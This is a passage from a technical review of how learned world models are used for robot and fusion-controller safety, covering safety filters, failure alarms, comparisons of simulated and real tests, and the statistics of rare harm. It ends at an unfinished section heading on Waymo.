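The bracket is 1 if the rollout enters an unsafe state at least once and 0 otherwise. Most safety budgets use the summed cost instead. Suppose one policy touches an obstacle ten times in one of 100 trials, and another touches it once in each of ten of 100 trials. Both have an average cost of 0.1 per trial, but their chances of any violation are 1% and 10%. FOSP trains its policy to maximize reward only in states where the predicted future cost is zero. In other states, it trains the policy to return to such a state, regardless of the task.

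When the arm begins to practise in a new layout, FOSP keeps the cautious policy and adds a second one. Each proposes an action, and the system is more likely to choose the action with the higher estimated value. This prevents the sudden loss of skill that often occurs when a policy trained on recordings starts learning from live practice.

Violations were close to zero in simulated tasks. Cao and colleagues report that, on the real arm, the policy adapted to unfamiliar layouts within a few trials while remaining safe. This approach needs such evidence of safety while a real machine is learning, but a few trials can reveal only frequent dangers.

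The 2026 hardware trials of SafeDojo and HaWMPO were also small, with at most 50 attempts per method.

### A fusion controller

The clearest case outside robotics is a controller for DIII-D, the largest magnetic fusion device in the United States. DIII-D is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields confine a very hot gas called plasma. Higher pressure produces more fusion but also makes a tearing instability more likely. During this instability, magnetic field lines break and rejoin in a pattern that lets heat escape. The plasma can then collapse in a disruption, which ends the experiment and can damage a large reactor.

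Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, already had a neural network that predicts how likely a tearing instability is, given recent measurements and the planned control settings. They used it as the world in which to train a controller. At each step the controller received the reward

R = β_N if T < k, and R = k − T if T ≥ k.

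β_N is the normalised plasma pressure, T is the predicted likelihood of tearing and k is a threshold that the operators choose. Below the threshold, more pressure earns more reward. Above it, pressure earns nothing and the reward is zero or negative. With k at 0.5, a plasma with a pressure of 2.0 and a likelihood of 0.4 earns 2.0. Raising the pressure to 2.4 at the price of a likelihood of 0.7 changes the reward to −0.2.

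The sharp drop in reward at the threshold avoids the weighting problem of a subtracted safety penalty, because no amount of pressure within a single step can make up for crossing the threshold. Over many steps the protection is weaker, because a controller that maximises total reward could still cross briefly if that led to enough pressure afterwards. If the network underestimates T, the controller can also cross the true danger threshold without losing reward.

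On the real device, the controller adjusted the power of the heating beams and the shape of the plasma. It kept the predicted likelihood of tearing below the threshold, even in conditions that favour it, and the plasma stayed in its high-performance state. In a comparison run under conventional control, a large instability developed and the plasma disrupted.

The predicted likelihood stayed low, but this is weak evidence by itself because the prediction comes from the same network that trained the controller. The absence of an actual instability is stronger evidence, because the machine's instruments could detect one independently. The team ran only a handful of discharges (single runs of a tokamak). That is enough to show that a policy trained in a learned model can control a real plasma, but not to establish how much less often disruptions would occur over years of operation. The team also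 didn't measure how many discharges a controller would have needed to learn the same skill on the device itself.

Fusion has an advantage over most robotics because earlier experiments had already recorded many instabilities. The network could learn about failure from these real examples without anyone having to cause new ones.

A later paper, *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trains a policy to do well even when the world model changes to the policy's disadvantage. This could help with the weakness in the DIII-D reward, which is that its predictor can be wrong in the controller's favour. The paper tests the policy on three tokamak control benchmarks with random disturbances, but not on a reactor.

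### From fewer trials to less harm

A method that needs a tenth of the real trials causes a tenth of the damage only if each trial carries the same risk. Suppose one method needs 1,000 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of breaking something, and a world-model method needs only 100. If the world-model policy is overconfident and has a 2% chance of breaking something on each attempt, the expected number of breakages rises from one to two. RWM-U's policies with a weak penalty were overconfident in this way.

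These studies do not report damage per trial. DayDreamer's robot arms earned rewards for moving objects, WMPO's robot for putting a piece in place, and the ANYmal robot for following speed commands. A dented gripper, a strained motor or a bruised hand would not have changed any of those rewards. Wang and colleagues trace the field's progress up to DayDreamer and beyond, and caution that this progress does not by itself establish improved safety.

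People also prevented some of the harm. They lifted the A1 away from the edge of its training area and could steer the ANYmal's virtual fence with a joystick. A full account would list each intervention and what would probably have happened without it, because otherwise a method that needs constant intervention can look as safe as one that needs none.

The benefit depends just as much on what the learned model is compared with. For walking robots, the usual alternative is a hand-built simulator, and the learned model has not prevented any real falls compared with that. The case for learned models is stronger where simulators are poor, as with soft objects, tight-fitting parts and plasma. The alternative there may well be practice on the machine itself. Reducing that practice tenfold, as WMPO did in simulation, would plausibly mean less wear and fewer breakages if the reduction held on hardware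 and the remaining attempts were no rougher.

The effect on harm is hardest to judge when a world model learns from recordings of failure. RWM-U took these recordings from a simulator, WMPO from its own robot's failed attempts, and the DIII-D controller from past experiments. In the last two cases real machines had already failed, so the world model did not prevent those failures. One set of recordings can train many later policies, which lowers the number of real failures per policy. But a policy that changes enough will fail in new ways, and WMPO's method for continued improvement collects another 128 real attempts in every round.

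## Safety checks that run on a world model during operation

A machine can also use a world model during operation to check its policy's actions. One kind of check predicts where a proposed action leads and replaces the action if the outcome looks dangerous. Another compares recent predictions with what happened and raises an alarm when the two diverge.

### Replacing an action before the robot takes it

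Some accidents, such as spilling a bag of sweets, are easy to recognise in a picture but very hard to describe in equations. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy developed the latent safety filter at Carnegie Mellon University to prevent such accidents (*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, 2025). The filter works on the world model's latent state, the compressed numerical summary that the model makes of each camera image.

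People first label recorded images as safe or failed. A small network then learns to give each latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure has already happened. A filter that used only this margin would act too late, because a robot that has yanked the bag upwards will spill the sweets whatever it does next. The filter therefore also learns a safety value V, using rollouts imagined by the world model:

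V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)},

where z′ is the state the model predicts after action a. In words, the value of a state is either its margin now or the best value the robot can still reach with its next action, whichever is lower. The same rule applies to the next state and the one after it, so V(z) is the lowest margin the robot will meet if it does its best to stay safe. If V(z) is negative, failure is unavoidable. In practice, the team adds a discount factor so that the learning settles on one answer.

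During operation, the filter encodes the current image, predicts the result of the policy's proposed action and looks up the safety value of that result. If the value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest safety value.

Suppose a robot is driving towards the edge of a loading dock, and its margin is its distance from the edge. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1 metre per step, and then it moves at the new speed. It is 5 metres from the edge, moving at 2 metres per step, and the policy proposes speeding up to 3. That would leave the robot 2 metres from the edge but unable to stop in time. Under full braking it would travel another 2 metres and then 1 more, ending 1 metre past the edge. That state has a value of −1, so the filter brakes instead. If the policy had proposed a steady speed of 2, the robot would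 be 3 metres from the edge and could stop within 1 more metre. That state has a value of 2, so the filter would not intervene.

### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch or tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The policy had been trained with a penalty for knocking them over, but without a filter it still did so in 36% of 50 attempts. With the filter, the rate fell to 20%, and the arm completed the task in all the remaining attempts. A different filter, which estimated the risk of a violation, lowered the rate to 22%, but at that setting the arm left 70% of attempts unfinished.

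The hardware test used a Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura's team trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed deliberate spills. A poor policy that lifted the bag by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4, and 3 of those spills were a single sweet. The filter did not interfere with a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 attempts with or without it.

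The same filter failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict. It also covers only the failure it learned. *AnySafe* (2025) relaxes that limit by letting a user specify the forbidden outcome with an image.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

The model's errors in unfamiliar territory can also mislead the filter. In one example, an imagined car drove into an obstacle that was missing from the recordings and reappeared in a safe place. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, responded with UNISafe, which counts unfamiliar predictions as failures. It replaces the margin with

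min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where u is the disagreement among several networks about the predicted step, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. Once u exceeds ε, the margin is negative. The safety value then steers the robot away from unfamiliar territory before it gets there, much as MOPO's penalty does during training.

In simulation, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Over 1,000 random starts, the results were:

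| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| UNISafe, counting ordinary randomness as unfamiliar | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

UNISafe prevented 10 more failures per 100 attempts than the original filter, but it overrode about five times as many actions and left 7 more attempts unfinished. The team does not report how many overrides were unnecessary. The team also replayed 50 sequences of movements that had collapsed the tower when a real robot arm played Jenga. Fewer of these sequences collapsed the tower under UNISafe than under the original filter.

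### What calibration guarantees

UNISafe sets ε by conformal prediction, using recordings held back from training. For each recording, it finds the level of disagreement that all but a small share of steps stay below. It then sets ε so that most of these levels fall below it. With 99 recordings and a target of 95%, ε is the 95th-lowest level. A new recording from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of staying below ε on all but that small share of steps.

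This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but it does not ensure that the filter will catch any particular share of dangers. Seo and colleagues note that a prediction can be familiar and still wrong. In a simulated car, raising the filter's threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it recognised from 95% to 43%.

Engineers can instead calibrate the filter on dangerous actions to limit how many it misses. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) collected 598 hazardous actions and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest danger score among them. A new hazardous action then has at most a 2% chance of scoring below the threshold and passing the filter, provided it comes from the same source as the 598. Those came from random actions, and the team has not yet extended the guarantee to actions chosen by a planner.

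### Alarms based on prediction error

The second kind of check compares a world model's predictions with what actually happens, so it needs no list of forbidden outcomes. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) used a world model to predict a small quadcopter's motion 16 steps ahead, then averaged the differences between predicted and measured values. This average error rose sharply when they hit the quadcopter with a broomstick and returned to normal once it had rebalanced. They did not report detection rates, and the full error for any prediction is known only after all 16 steps have passed.

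The best detection figures come from surgical robotics. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested an alarm on two simulated tasks and two real ones with synthetic tissue. They trained the world model only on successful demonstrations and set the threshold for each task at the highest alarm score in 19 successful runs. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the alarm detected 95.6% of 320 failures and gave false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs. It detected only 46.2% of failures with a fixed camera.

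The alarm's performance depended heavily on how it measured error. A version that used plain prediction error from the same world model detected only about 20% of failures, because it compared the outcome with a single prediction and so penalised harmless variation. The successful version measured how unlikely the outcome was, given the preceding images and commands. It did worse on failures that arose naturally (87.8%) than on those the team had induced (98.7%).

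On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. It took 0.44 seconds for a dropped needle and 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position. An instrument moving at 2 centimetres a second would travel about 2 centimetres during the average delay. An alarm with that delay may be soon enough to stop a robot that is carrying on without its needle, but not to prevent a tear that happens as the instrument slips. The team measured these delays by replaying recordings. The system has no way to recover from a failure.

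An alarm can also trigger a correction. Many vision-language-action models carry out a series of movements without processing new camera images until it ends. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to monitor the camera images during the series, and an alarm makes the policy revise the remaining movements. With a target of false alarms in 5% of episodes, the system caught 77.9% of failures in time, compared with 48.6% for a version that did not use the robot's commands. The commands help because a change in the image that is normal when the robot turns would be abnormal if it were stationary.

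In simulated household tasks, using these alarms to decide when to replan gave a success rate of 31.5%, compared with 27.6% for replanning about as often at regular intervals. Other additions raised the rate to 36.1%. Liu and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the first unnecessary intervention in an otherwise successful episode. It does not cover missed failures, safety after a correction, or changed conditions.

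Two other projects report practical limits. *Foresight* (2026) cautions that large world models may run too slowly to monitor fast movements. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) used a world model's uncertainty as an alarm on a real two-armed robot. The alarm worked, but the data violated the assumptions behind its calibration.

### Shared blind spots

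A filter built on the same world model as the policy may miss the same dangers as the policy. Suppose the loading dock is wet, and braking removes only a quarter as much speed per step as the model predicts. The filter still rates a steady speed of 2 as safe, but the robot goes over the edge. A policy trained in the same model also relies on its overestimate of braking. Wang and colleagues call this common-mode failure and trace it to shared data and representations.

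*When World Models Lie* tested a similar case in 2026 with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast as expected in a slippery area. UNISafe's networks had all learned from recordings that didn't include that area, so their predictions agreed but were wrong, and the car crashed. Singh had likewise found that disagreement between networks understates their errors.

The prediction error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery area. The paper's own filter uses this error to set a radius around each prediction and acts on the lowest safety value within that radius. As a result, the filter intervened early enough to steer the car away from the obstacle.

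The paper also reports 480 runs on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the original latent filter prevented few misses, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. When the world model received images about two-thirds of a second late, the best of the other filters prevented half as many misses as the new filter. These runs replayed fixed movements, so they did not show whether the robot could finish its task after an override. In a simulated task where the robot could try to finish, the new filter left more attempts unfinished once the model's predictions became less reliable. UNISafe had fewer failures under those conditions but often stalled.

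The new filter measures prediction error between latent states, so it can still share some blind spots with the world model. If the encoder discards an obstacle, the obstacle is missing from both the prediction and the observation, and the filter detects no error.

### Separate models, sensors and limits

One remedy is to give the filter its own encoder. Mootz's team tested this in a simulated maze where a ball had to avoid a block that only the camera could detect. They compared a filter that used the planner's latent state with one whose encoder was trained only on safety labels, and calibrated both to miss 2% of hazards. Both came close to that target overall, but the planner-based filter missed 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block, compared with 2.9% for the filter with its own encoder. A filter can therefore meet its overall target while missing a much larger share of one kind of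 hazard.

The filter with a separate encoder also blocked fewer safe actions than the planner-based filter (16% instead of 30%). The planner reached 72% of its goals with the separate encoder, as many as with no filter, but 39% with the planner-based filter. Adding safety labels to the world model's own training made little difference. However, more runs ended in contact with a wall under the separate encoder (6% instead of 1%). Both filters were tested in one maze and learned from the same recordings, so the result supports using a separate encoder but does not show whether separate data would help.

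*CheckVLA* trains its monitor separately from the policy, partly on recordings of failures and deliberate disturbances. Its main comparison removes the robot's commands from the monitor, so it doesn't show how much the separate training helped. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) instead makes predictions in the policy's own internal representation, to retain information that matters for control. The surgical alarm also shared an image encoder and demonstrations with its policy, and it still detected most failures. Such sharing may therefore matter less for an alarm that detects failures as they happen than for a filter that has to predict them.

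Separate training doesn't help if the sensors can't detect the danger. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. With an ordinary camera, the safety filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With a thermal camera as well, it lifted the pan every time. A third version, which used thermal images only in training, did the same, though at less consistent temperatures. Recognising the danger was not enough, because the first version often intervened early but its fallback action left the pan on the heat.

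In another of their tests, a robot poured from an opaque bottle that might contain rice. After calibration, the camera-only filter and the one with a touch sensor each allowed 14% of pours from a full bottle. But the camera-only filter blocked 82% of harmless pours from an empty bottle, compared with 40% for the one with a touch sensor.

Simple physical limits depend least on the world model. Halving a robot's top speed cuts its collision energy at that speed to a quarter, even if every prediction is wrong. Huang and colleagues likewise suggest that a dedicated check may be enough for a simple fault such as a frozen camera. A speed limit can't replace a filter where the danger is a spill or a toppled stack, because these can happen at low speed. It could still reduce the damage when a filter fails, but neither Mootz and colleagues nor *When World Models Lie* tested a speed limit together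 with a filter.

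## Comparisons of simulated and real test results

Engineers can run a finished policy through thousands of simulated attempts before anyone has to stand near the machine. This is a useful safety test only if a policy's score in simulation predicts its real score. Several teams have checked this by running the same tests in both settings.

### Google DeepMind's Veo study

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compares a video world model with more than 1,600 attempts by real robots. The model is a version of Veo 2, Google's text-to-video model, trained further on recordings of robots. Given an image of the scene and a series of planned robot poses, it generates what the robot's four cameras would show.

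Eight versions of a vision-language-action model controlled ALOHA 2, a two-armed robot, in five tabletop tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. The tests covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction, some with misspelled or Spanish instructions, and were run both on the real robot and in a world model. The world model ranked the eight versions accurately by success rate, but its predicted rates were lower than the real ones.

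The team then tested changes that were absent from the policies' training. They used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, then rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables. For the strongest policy, the world model predicted that soft toys would matter least, a new background more and a new object most, and the real tests showed the same order. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these types of change was 0.86. But this is based on only four pairs of averages, and four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would show a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time.

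The video models in *DreamTrue* showed successes that never happened, and those in *WorldFailBench* missed sharp drops in success. Underestimating success isn't necessarily safer than these errors. The Veo scores, like those in *WorldFailBench*, count completed tasks, not harm, so a low predicted success rate doesn't mean that the model overestimates danger.

Each simulated episode lasted eight seconds, so the test could not reveal a hazard that takes longer to develop. The model also simulated contact poorly, particularly with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. People had to watch and score the generated videos, which limits how many a team can use.

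### A simulated gripper and a human hand

The Veo team also used the model for red-teaming, which means looking for situations in which a system misbehaves. They generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, such as a request for "the bottle" when one of several bottles was unsafe to handle. They kept only scenes in which the danger depended on what the robot did next, because a simple filter could reject an instruction that was dangerous from the start.

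In one scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly while a person's hand was close to it. The simulated gripper moved to the block and touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The team recreated these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

This is direct evidence that a learned simulator can reveal a hazard before it injures someone. But Choromanski and colleagues give only examples. They don't report how many predicted hazards failed to recur with real props, or how often the robot behaved dangerously in scenes that had looked safe in the model. An engineer would need the second figure to know how much danger remains after fixing every hazard found in the model.

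### RoboWorld and a real leaderboard

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, July 2026) reported even closer agreement on rankings. It used results from RoboArena, a benchmark in which evaluators at different sites test policies on real robot arms. A world model generated a total of 4,186 rollouts across eight policies, each rollout lasting 30 seconds and starting from the first images of a real RoboArena episode. A vision-language model scored each rollout from 0 to 5. The policies' average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with their scores on the real leaderboard. The evaluation took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

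The scoring scale is meant to separate the policy's mistakes from the world model's. A rollout scores 1 if the generated video breaks down as the robot approaches the object, 3 if it breaks down at the moment of contact, and 5 if the robot completes the task. When the team counted only completed tasks, the correlation fell to 0.901.

Giving credit for partial progress is reasonable for comparing skill but not for testing safety. Objects get damaged and people get hurt during contact, so a video that breaks down at that moment doesn't show whether the robot would have caused harm. A safety test would have to treat such a rollout as missing evidence.

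Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to look like mine tunnels, operating rooms and other places where testing a robot is difficult. Scores from these scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the same leaderboard. But the leaderboard's results came from the unedited settings, and nobody tested the policies in a real mine. The high correlation therefore shows that the new scenery barely changed the ranking inside the world model, but dust or poor light in a real mine might change it a great deal.

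### Ranking policies and estimating accident rates

A simulator can rank policies correctly by risk even when its risk estimates are far from the real values. Suppose three policies cause 1, 2 and 4 collisions per 1,000 real trips, and a world model predicts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The ranking is right and the correlation is 1, but each predicted rate is a tenth of the real one. A developer could use this model to choose the safest of the three policies, but not to decide whether that policy is safe enough to release.

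A world model's ranking of policies also has to account for safety. In *SafeDojo*'s trial on real robot arms, WoVR was not far behind SafeDojo in completed tasks but usually touched the box in its way. A world model that ranked policies by completed tasks could have correctly placed the two close together and still missed this difference in safety.

### The same driving tests in simulation and on a track

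Driving researchers have compared individual failures, as well as averages, in simulated and real tests. These comparisons show how well single simulated results predict real ones, but they don't measure the extra errors of a learned model because the simulators were hand-built.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran the same driving software in a simulator and in a full-size car. The car had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. The team simulated 1,294 versions of this scene with different timings. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of versions. They then repeated seven versions on a test track, using a dummy as the pedestrian:

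| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 |

One of the five unsafe runs in the top row ended in a collision, after the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The team found this real danger by using the simulator to choose tests, and could have missed it by picking tests at random. In the unsafe run that the simulator had not predicted, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. Real runs also varied widely. In five repeats of one version, the car's closest distance to the dummy ranged from about 3 to 14 metres.

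Overall, 14 of the 15 runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. However, most scenes look safe in simulation, so even a low rate of missed dangers can matter. For example, a simulator might flag 200 of 10,000 scenes (2%) as unsafe, of which five in eight, or 125, are truly unsafe. If 1% of the other 9,800 are also unsafe, the simulator has missed 98 dangerous scenes, or 44% of the total. Fifteen track runs are far too few to show whether the real rate of missed dangers is 1% or 10%.

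In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran many more tests by using a car one-sixteenth of full size. Three neural networks had to keep the car in its lane on a small indoor track and on a digital copy of the track. The team distorted the camera images with blur, noise, fog and other effects, and compared 285 pairs of physical and simulated tests. Failures were equally severe in both settings in 58% of pairs, worse on the physical car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. Of 86 tests that the networks passed in simulation, they failed 25 on the physical track.

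When Stocco and colleagues added patterns designed to mislead the networks, the simulator instead overstated the failures, which were worse in simulation in 16 of 36 pairs and never worse on the physical car. Because the simulator understated some hazards and overstated others, engineers could not correct it with a single safety margin. Part of the gap may come from the networks, because the team trained separate copies on simulated and real images.

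They also found a way to decide which simulated passes to check on the physical car. They measured how uncertain each network was during its simulated drive and selected the more uncertain half of the passed tests. Repeating only those would have revealed 21 of the 25 failures and saved about 13 hours. In all four missed failures, the car left the track and could not return. The team set the cut-off using the same tests, so it might work less well on new ones.

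*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) examines the source of such differences by comparing simulation, real driving and two hybrid tests on a small car. In the first hybrid, the real car moved around a track but received simulated sensor data. In the second, it received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. The second hybrid reproduced real failures best, and differences in what the car perceived mattered more than differences in how it moved. This gives some reason to expect that a world model trained on real camera footage could make driving tests more realistic, though the study did not test one.

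### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Engineers don't have to choose between a few expensive real trials and many unreliable simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. They run some scenes in both settings and calculate

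estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score).

The estimated real score is the average score across a large set of simulated scenes, plus a correction. The correction is the average real score minus the average simulated score in scenes tested both ways. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 60 scenes tested both ways, it succeeds in 82% in simulation but 70% in reality. The correction is −12 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 68%.

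This estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor, provided the paired scenes are a random sample of the same kinds of scene. A poor simulator only makes the estimate less precise. The number of real trials saved depends on how well a simulated result predicts the real result in the same scene. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the variance of such an estimate when engineers give the simulated results the best possible weight. Compared with using the real trials alone, the variance is multiplied by

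1 − [k / (k + n)] × ρ².

Here n is the number of paired trials, k is the number of additional simulated trials, and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results in individual trials. The square of ρ is the share of variation in real results that simulated results can account for.

If ρ is 0.7 and simulation is unlimited, k / (k + n) approaches 1 and the variance falls to 1 − 0.49 = 51% of its value without simulation. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so 51 paired trials would be as precise as 100 real trials without simulation. With only three extra simulated trials for each paired one, the variance falls to 63%. If ρ is 0.3, even unlimited simulation reduces the variance by only 9%. Saving 90% of the real trials would require a correlation of about 0.95.

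Badithela and colleagues measured the saving on a real Franka arm that picked up toy kitchen items and other objects. They used a physics simulator and 60 paired evaluations. They tested a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate and π0, a general-purpose robot policy that they had trained further on seven objects.

| Policy | Starting positions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
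| Tomato policy | 5, averaged for each object | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0 | 4 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0 | 3 | −0.05 | None |

The team repeated the π0 test with only one change, leaving out the hardest starting position. The simulator had predicted that this position would be difficult, but it could not predict which attempts from the other three would fail. The correlation between simulated and real results therefore depends on the mix of tests as well as the simulator, so engineers have to measure it again for each new policy and set of tasks.

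The savings are smaller than the formula suggests, partly because the method in the table subtracts the full simulated score instead of choosing the best weight. If real and simulated scores vary equally, this multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ), so simulation helps only when the correlation ρ is above 0.5. The team also calculated confidence intervals that are valid for small samples. In a separate test, with a second simulator standing in for reality, a simpler method could give intervals that contained the true average less often than the stated confidence level. In a safety test, this could make engineers too confident in a policy.

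The table is also imperfect evidence, because the extra simulated objects came from an online library and only approximated the mix of real ones. The team did not test a learned simulator, but they suggest measuring the same correlation for video world models, which would show directly how many real trials such a model can replace.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Chen, Mahboob and Weng) proposes a method that doesn't require the simulator to resemble reality. Before each real trial, a collection of simulators predicts whether the result will be above or below the average so far. Trials with more confident predictions get more weight in the final estimate. In a test on a small robot arm, this gave a more accurate estimate of how precisely the arm placed objects than a plain average of the same number of trials. But the weights can bias the estimate if they are related to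 the results. For example, if dangerous trials tended to get low weights, the policy would look safer than it is.

### Why agreement between averages is not enough

RoboWorld's correlation of 0.989 is calculated from the average scores of eight different policies, but the variance formula requires the correlation between individual trials of one policy. Each average covers about 520 simulated rollouts, so most of the disagreement between individual trials cancels out. Putting 0.989 into the formula would give 1 − 0.978, or about 2%, and lead to the mistaken conclusion that two real trials could replace 100.

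Suppose every policy has the same failure rate in simulation as in reality, but the failures occur in unrelated scenes. The correlation between simulated and real results is then 1 for policy averages but 0 for individual trials. A simulated failure in one scene doesn't help predict whether the robot will fail there in reality, so pairing the trials gives no more precise an estimate than real trials alone.

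### Rare harm and the rule of three

Success rates are fairly easy to estimate because robots still fail often. Serious injuries should be so rare that a test may not contain any. If the chance of harm in each trial is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

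After 300 harmless trials, the true rate of harm could be as high as 1%. Even 1,600 harmless trials, about as many as the Veo team ran on real robots, would only rule out rates above about 1 in 530. At that rate, a robot that makes 1,000 movements a day would hurt someone about twice a day.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's rate is no higher, a developer would need 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

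The calculation also assumes the software and driving conditions stay the same. A developer who updates the software monthly would have to restart the mileage count after each update or show that the earlier miles still apply, so mileage alone is a poor test before release.

Paired trials don't get around this limit. A real accident either also happens in the matching simulation or does not, so

real accident rate ≤ simulated accident rate + rate of accidents that the simulation misses.

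With enough simulation, a developer can measure the simulated accident rate to any precision. But if n paired trials contain no missed accident, the rate of missed accidents could still be as high as 3/n. Even if the simulated accident rate were zero, the developer would need 275 million real miles to reach the same limit. The variance formula doesn't help either, because if no real trial ends in an accident, the real results don't vary and their correlation with the simulated results is undefined.

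Engineers could instead use a graded measure, such as how many seconds remained before a collision. This varies from trial to trial, so a simulator may be able to predict it. But to infer accident rates from the average, engineers would have to assume a fixed relationship between near misses and accidents. Luo and colleagues note that their method estimates averages, and developers also have to measure rare extremes and known types of failure.

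### When simulation can reduce the number of real trials

Simulation can help measure rare harm by running dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality and giving their results less weight to compensate. This method is called importance sampling. If a situation is 100 times as common in the test as in normal use, each of its results counts for a hundredth as much.

Suppose a worker steps out in front of a warehouse robot on 1 in 10,000 trips. To show that the robot hits people on fewer than one trip in a million, a company would need about 3 million ordinary trips without a collision. It could show the same with 300 staged tests in which a dummy steps out. If the robot never hits the dummy, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the chance of a collision each time someone steps out. Multiplying this by 1 in 10,000 gives an upper limit of one collision per million trips.

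This saving depends on knowing how often people step out. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000 trips, the upper limit is ten times higher. The company also has to assume that the dummy moves as workers do and that collisions have no other cause. If the robot can also hit someone while reversing, the 300 tests don't measure that risk. Badithela and colleagues similarly note that guarantees from earlier tests of self-driving software can be biased, because the real mix of situations is hard to reproduce in a simulator.

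Chen, Mahboob and Weng note that robotics researchers usually use the simulator only to decide which real tests to run. The simulator's errors then matter less, because the results still come from a real machine. If the simulator leads the team to run harmless tests, the team wastes time but doesn't record a collision as a success. The estimated accident rate stays correct as long as the tests can include every dangerous situation and the results are weighted accurately. Fremont's team similarly used simulation to pick seven track tests from 1,294 candidates, but did not weight the results to estimate an accident rate.

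Replacing the staged tests with rollouts in a world model also requires assuming that the model predicts collisions when they would really happen. Three million simulated encounters without a collision would give an apparent upper limit of one collision in 10 billion trips. But a model trained only on dry floors might always show the robot stopping in time on a wet floor, and the calculation would then give the same limit however many people the real robot hit.

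Developers can test this assumption on real collisions, using crashes with dummies or accident records. To show with 95% confidence that a model predicts at least 90% of collisions, they would need 29 real collisions, all predicted correctly, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. These collisions would also have to be typical of those the new policy might cause, which is hard to establish for a policy that has not yet operated among people.

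## Operating records of deployed systems

Robotaxis have carried the public without a human driver since 2020, and companies in the United States have had to report robotaxi crashes to the federal government since 2021. Developers run their driving software for far more simulated miles than real ones. If training in simulation reduces injuries, the effect might appear in these crash records.

Waymo, the industry leader, publishes its driverless mileage, and its crash rates are far below those of human drivers. But those rates reflect everything the company does, and its newest learned simulator is a recent addition, so they don't isolate the simulator's effect.

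### The Waymo World Model

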